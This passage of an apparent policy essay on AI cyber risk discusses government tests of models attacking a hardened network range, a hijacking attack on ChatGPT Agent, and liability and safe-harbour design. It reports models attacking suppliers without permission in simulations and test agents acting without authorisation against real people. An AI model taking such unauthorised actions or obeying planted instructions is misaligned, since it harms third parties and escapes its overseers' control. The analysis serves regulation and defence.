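These figures come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. If the newer model's true success rate were under about 78%, it would have less than a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve runs. In April, AISI had reported the first complete success on an easier network, where Claude Mythos Preview finished a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

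The newer model's twelve runs cost only about $2,000 in computing. The expensive parts were the network, the specialists and access to the models with their safeguards switched off. OpenAI is unlikely to give a travel agency that access. No single deployer would pay for all this, because every other deployer would benefit equally from the result.

Government testers can find weaknesses in finished products too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. A lawsuit might eventually have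 exposed the flaws, but only after someone had exploited them.

Zero Energy leaves some important things uncertain. Nobody was defending the network, and Windows had one of its main protections turned off and only had patches from before September. Unlike most companies, the fictional firm used no cloud services. A router setup error also let the models reach protected internal services from the start. The test therefore measured what they could do once inside, and is much weaker evidence of whether they could have broken in. AISI plans to test models starting both inside and outside the network next time.

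The NCSC nonetheless told organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to take old systems offline. They may have little time to do so. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap holds, which AISI cautioned it might not, attackers could run a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without any safeguards by mid-2027. A minimum standard that takes two years to revise would be too slow to protect against this.

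AISI tests OpenAI's models under a voluntary agreement, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the company. So far this does not seem to have kept it from reporting unfavorable results. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. The European Union has a firmer basis for its tests, because the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, appoint outside experts and request access, including to source code.

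Private firms can also do some of this work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular carried out the evaluation with OpenAI, and a company could choose a less demanding tester.

### Who now has which duty

The duties already in law, or close to it, fall on very different parties.

| Law | Who must act | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
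|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | For deployers: follow instructions, assign trained overseers, monitor, keep logs, report serious incidents | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU network-security directive (NIS2) | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Manage security risks, including those from suppliers; give warning of serious incidents within 24 hours | In force through national laws |
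| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres, managed IT providers, critical suppliers | Security measures and incident reports | Still in Parliament in late November |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of tools that influence important decisions about people | Documentation, notices, records, human review | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | The largest AI developers | Publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents; Illinois adds audits from 2028 | California in force; the others start in January 2027 |

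Almost none of these rules apply to the travel agency. An assistant that answers questions about bookings is not a high-risk system under the AI Act. Colorado's law covers decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits, and doesn't require anyone to secure the system. An agency with forty staff is normally too small for the network-security directive, which doesn't list travel agencies anyway. In Europe, the agency's main security duty comes from data-protection law, which requires appropriate protection for the customer files whether or not an AI system can read them.

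Even where the AI Act applies to a deployer, the deployer's duties depend largely on the provider's instructions. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to use and monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. If the instructions don't cover hidden text in emails, a deployer could follow them perfectly and still be open to attack.

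The AI Act lists safety components in the water supply as high-risk, but the waterworks agent might not count as one. Under the preamble to the July amendment, a system has a safety function when its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, but not when it is intended only to improve performance or automate work. A supplier that sold its chemical-dosing agent purely as a way to save money could therefore argue that the high-risk rules did not apply, though an attack on it would be just as dangerous. The cities' water companies would still have to secure their systems under network-security law.

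Colorado's law does address how developers and deployers share liability, which security rules mostly do not. In a discrimination case, it divides fault between them according to how much each contributed, and it generally voids any contract in which one agrees to cover the other's liability for the other's own acts. A similar clause for security would stop a developer from using an indemnity to make the travel agency pay for the developer's carelessness.

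### One AI regulator or several sector regulators

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license the most capable models. The British government instead left AI that year to existing regulators, which knew how their own industries would use it. The new Bill also relies on existing regulators. The communications regulator Ofcom would oversee data centres, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The data-protection regulator would oversee managed IT providers, and the energy regulator would share responsibility for companies that control large electrical loads remotely, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*.

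Supporters of a single regulator and supporters of several can both point to expertise. A water regulator knows which chemical doses are dangerous and how quickly an operator could notice one, but it probably doesn't know how often a model follows a planted instruction. Few people do. The European Union's amendment urges the Commission to give its AI Office enough permanent specialists, and ten sector regulators would all be competing for the same few people.

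The argument for collecting incident reports in one place is much stronger. Suppose ten sector regulators each normally hear of two AI breaches a month, and a flaw in a widely used model then doubles that number. Each regulator sees four breaches instead of two, which happens by chance about one month in seven, so none has much reason to investigate. A central office would see 40 instead of 20, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 months. The sector regulators could get the same benefit by sending their reports to a common database, provided they used the same definitions.

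Having several regulators can leave gaps, especially for suppliers that belong to no particular industry. The British Bill addresses this by letting regulators designate a company as a critical supplier if its failure could seriously disrupt the economy or everyday life. Regulators' requirements can also overlap. A cloud company that runs its own data centres might have to meet two sets of duties for the same operations, and Microsoft has asked for an exemption to prevent that.

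Other laws avoid overlap by deferring to sector rules. Under the AI Act, banks meet the duty to monitor high-risk systems by following financial regulations on internal governance. Colorado exempts many health-care organisations and treats insurers that follow existing insurance rules as compliant. This avoids duplicate work only if the older rules cover the new risk. Rules on a bank's internal governance may not cover planted instructions.

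Rules can also differ for no good reason. A large developer has 15 days to report a serious safety incident in California but will have 72 hours in New York. Organisations under the EU's network-security directive must give a first warning within 24 hours. The definitions of an incident differ too, so a company may spend the first day of an emergency working out whom it must notify.

Banking provides evidence that regulators can apply the same rules inconsistently. Many American banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed timetable. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, uses this to compare how the two groups rated the same banks. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often. Where state examiners were more lenient, more banks failed. Banks could also sometimes choose their supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage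 lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and which Congress abolished after the financial crisis.

A single regulator has the opposite weakness, because its mistakes affect everyone. Britain put most financial supervision under one body, the Financial Services Authority, in 2001. The authority failed to see how fragile the bank Northern Rock was before customers rushed to withdraw their money in 2007, and in 2013 the government divided the authority's work between two new bodies. This example does not show that several regulators are better than one, since the United States had many financial regulators and fared no better.

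AISI has made mistakes of its own. During a routine hacking test in 2026, agents it was running took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and AISI had to tighten its security. Private testers can make similar mistakes, as Irregular did when it gave Meta's model internet access.

The more power a central body has, the more its mistakes matter. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government resisted, saying Britain could not simply turn AI off. If hospitals and banks rely on the same model, switching it off by mistake would cause the kind of shared failure the power was supposed to prevent.

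The European Union combines a central regulator with national ones. Its AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose model beneath it, with some exceptions for specially regulated sectors. National authorities supervise deployers outside the group. If a high-risk system from such a group failed at a French insurer, the AI Office would deal with the developer and a French authority with the insurer. The French authority could ask the AI Office to act, but might wait up to four months to hear whether it would, which is a long time if attackers are already using the flaw.

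Still, some division of this kind seems right. A model's weaknesses are the same in every industry, so it makes sense for one body to test models, collect incident reports and supervise developers. The access an agent needs depends on its job, which a water or banking regulator understands better. The testing body should also publish its methods, so outsiders can check its results before every sector relies on them.

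### How a standard affects a lawsuit

A regulator's standard can enter a later court case in three ways. One is as a floor, which a firm must meet but which doesn't protect it from lawsuits. Under Colorado's law, for example, compliance is no defence to breaking any other law. A floor fits Shavell's finding that a modest standard combined with liability usually does better than either alone.

A standard can also serve as evidence. In many American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage that occurred. In the emergency contact's case, the court would have to decide whether the travel agency had switched on the required setting, which is easier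 than deciding whether the agency took reasonable care.

Compliance is usually weaker evidence of care than a violation is of negligence. In 1932, Judge Hand and his colleagues held a tug company liable for two barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tug companies supplied them. A deployer that followed common practice in 2025 could likewise be held liable if it had ignored the NCSC's warning.

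The third possibility is a safe harbour. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence to certain data breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework. Connecticut's version, from 2021, protects companies only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses. For medical products, the US Supreme Court has held that federal approval blocks many lawsuits over devices but not lawsuits over inadequate warnings on drugs.

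### Schwartzstein and Shleifer's case for safe harbours

Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument applies to activities that are worth more to society than to the firms that carry them out. Suppose clinics could use an agent that spots patients who need urgent tests, and each agent is worth $100,000 a year to society. Each clinic keeps between $5,000 and $100,000 of this, with clinics spread evenly across that range. An accident costs $800,000. Sound agents have a 5% chance of an accident each year, which no precaution can reduce. Unsound agents have a 10% chance, but $40,000 a year of precautions would cut it to 2%.

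Courts make mistakes. After an accident at a clinic that took no precautions, the court correctly recognises an unsound agent 80% of the time but wrongly condemns a sound one 40% of the time. To make clinics with unsound agents take precautions, the award must be at least $500,000, because

10% × 80% × $500,000 = $40,000.

A clinic with a sound agent then expects to pay 5% × 40% × $500,000, or $10,000 a year. The agent is worth less than that to about 5% of these clinics, so they give it up, and society loses $60,000 a year for each clinic that does.

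A regulator could examine the agents in advance and protect clinics from liability if it judged their agents sound. Society would gain an average of about $3,200 for each clinic cleared with a sound agent. It would lose about $7,800 for each clinic cleared with an unsound one, because that clinic would no longer take precautions. A full safe harbour is therefore worthwhile only if at least 71% of the agents the regulator clears are sound.

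If an accident cost $1.2 million instead, an unsound agent without precautions would do more harm than good, and full protection would be wrong. The best policy for cleared clinics would be to cut the award to $250,000, the highest amount that would not drive out any clinic with a sound agent. Even this cut would be worthwhile only if the regulator was right about at least 95% of the agents it cleared.

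The case for protection disappears if courts seldom find sound agents at fault or if clinics keep nearly all the benefit themselves. Schwartzstein and Shleifer also assume that firms can always pay and that regulators make only honest mistakes. In their model, fining a firm before any accident is a bad idea because it exposes sound firms to unnecessary costs. This result does not count against the $370,000 fine for the waterworks firm, which is useful because that firm could not pay after a disaster.

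One objection to a safe harbour is that it ends a firm's incentive to exceed the standard. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model can't address this objection because a firm in it either takes the one available precaution or doesn't. Losing that incentive can greatly increase harm. If the payroll bureau had an even chance of paying for a breach, a safe harbour set at $39,100 would save it $22,500 on care and increase expected harm from $20,000 to $190,000 a year.

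An outdated standard makes this worse. A safe harbour based on 2025 risk assessments would now protect companies for relying on analysis that the NCSC has told them to discard. Legislators could reduce the damage by making the protection expire after a year or withdrawing it from firms that ignore an official warning. Connecticut's approach also keeps some incentive to do more, because a careless company still has to compensate its victims.

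The travel agency has a weak claim to any safe harbour. It keeps much of its assistant's benefit through lower staff costs, so it doesn't need protection to make the assistant worth using. Clinics may have a better claim, if a regulator can reliably tell sound agents from unsound ones. Doing so with 95% accuracy looks out of reach for now, given that Zero Energy defeated AISI's forecast within the year.

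### Matching the design to the harm

The best combination depends on why liability falls short.

| Harm | Most useful tools | Who should regulate | Safe harbour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records wiped at one business that can afford to sue | Liability, with a low minimum standard | The sector regulator, if there is one | No |
| A $10 fee added to 500,000 bills | Compulsory reports and fines | A consumer or financial regulator | No |
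| A forged invoice paid by an agent | A fixed rule on refunds, as for British scam victims | The payments regulator | Only where the rule says exactly what each firm must do |
| Poisoned water from a firm with few assets | Licences, inspections and compulsory insurance | The water regulator, advised by AI specialists | No |
| One flaw at thousands of deployers | Model tests, pooled reports, duties on developers, manual fallbacks for deployers | One AI body for developers, sector regulators for deployers | No |
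| Accidents with a valuable medical agent that clinics hesitate to use | Advance approval | The medical regulator | Partial, if approval is accurate |

The travel agency's leak belongs partly in the second row, since most of its 20,000 victims would never sue. A data-protection regulator could require the address rule, at least for assistants that read mail from strangers. If it required the rule at 10,000 agencies, and exceptions raised the cost to $100,000 at a fifth of them, the rule would waste $40 million a year at those agencies and gain $400 million at the others. The regulator could avoid most of this waste by exempting any agency that gave its assistant no access to customer files.
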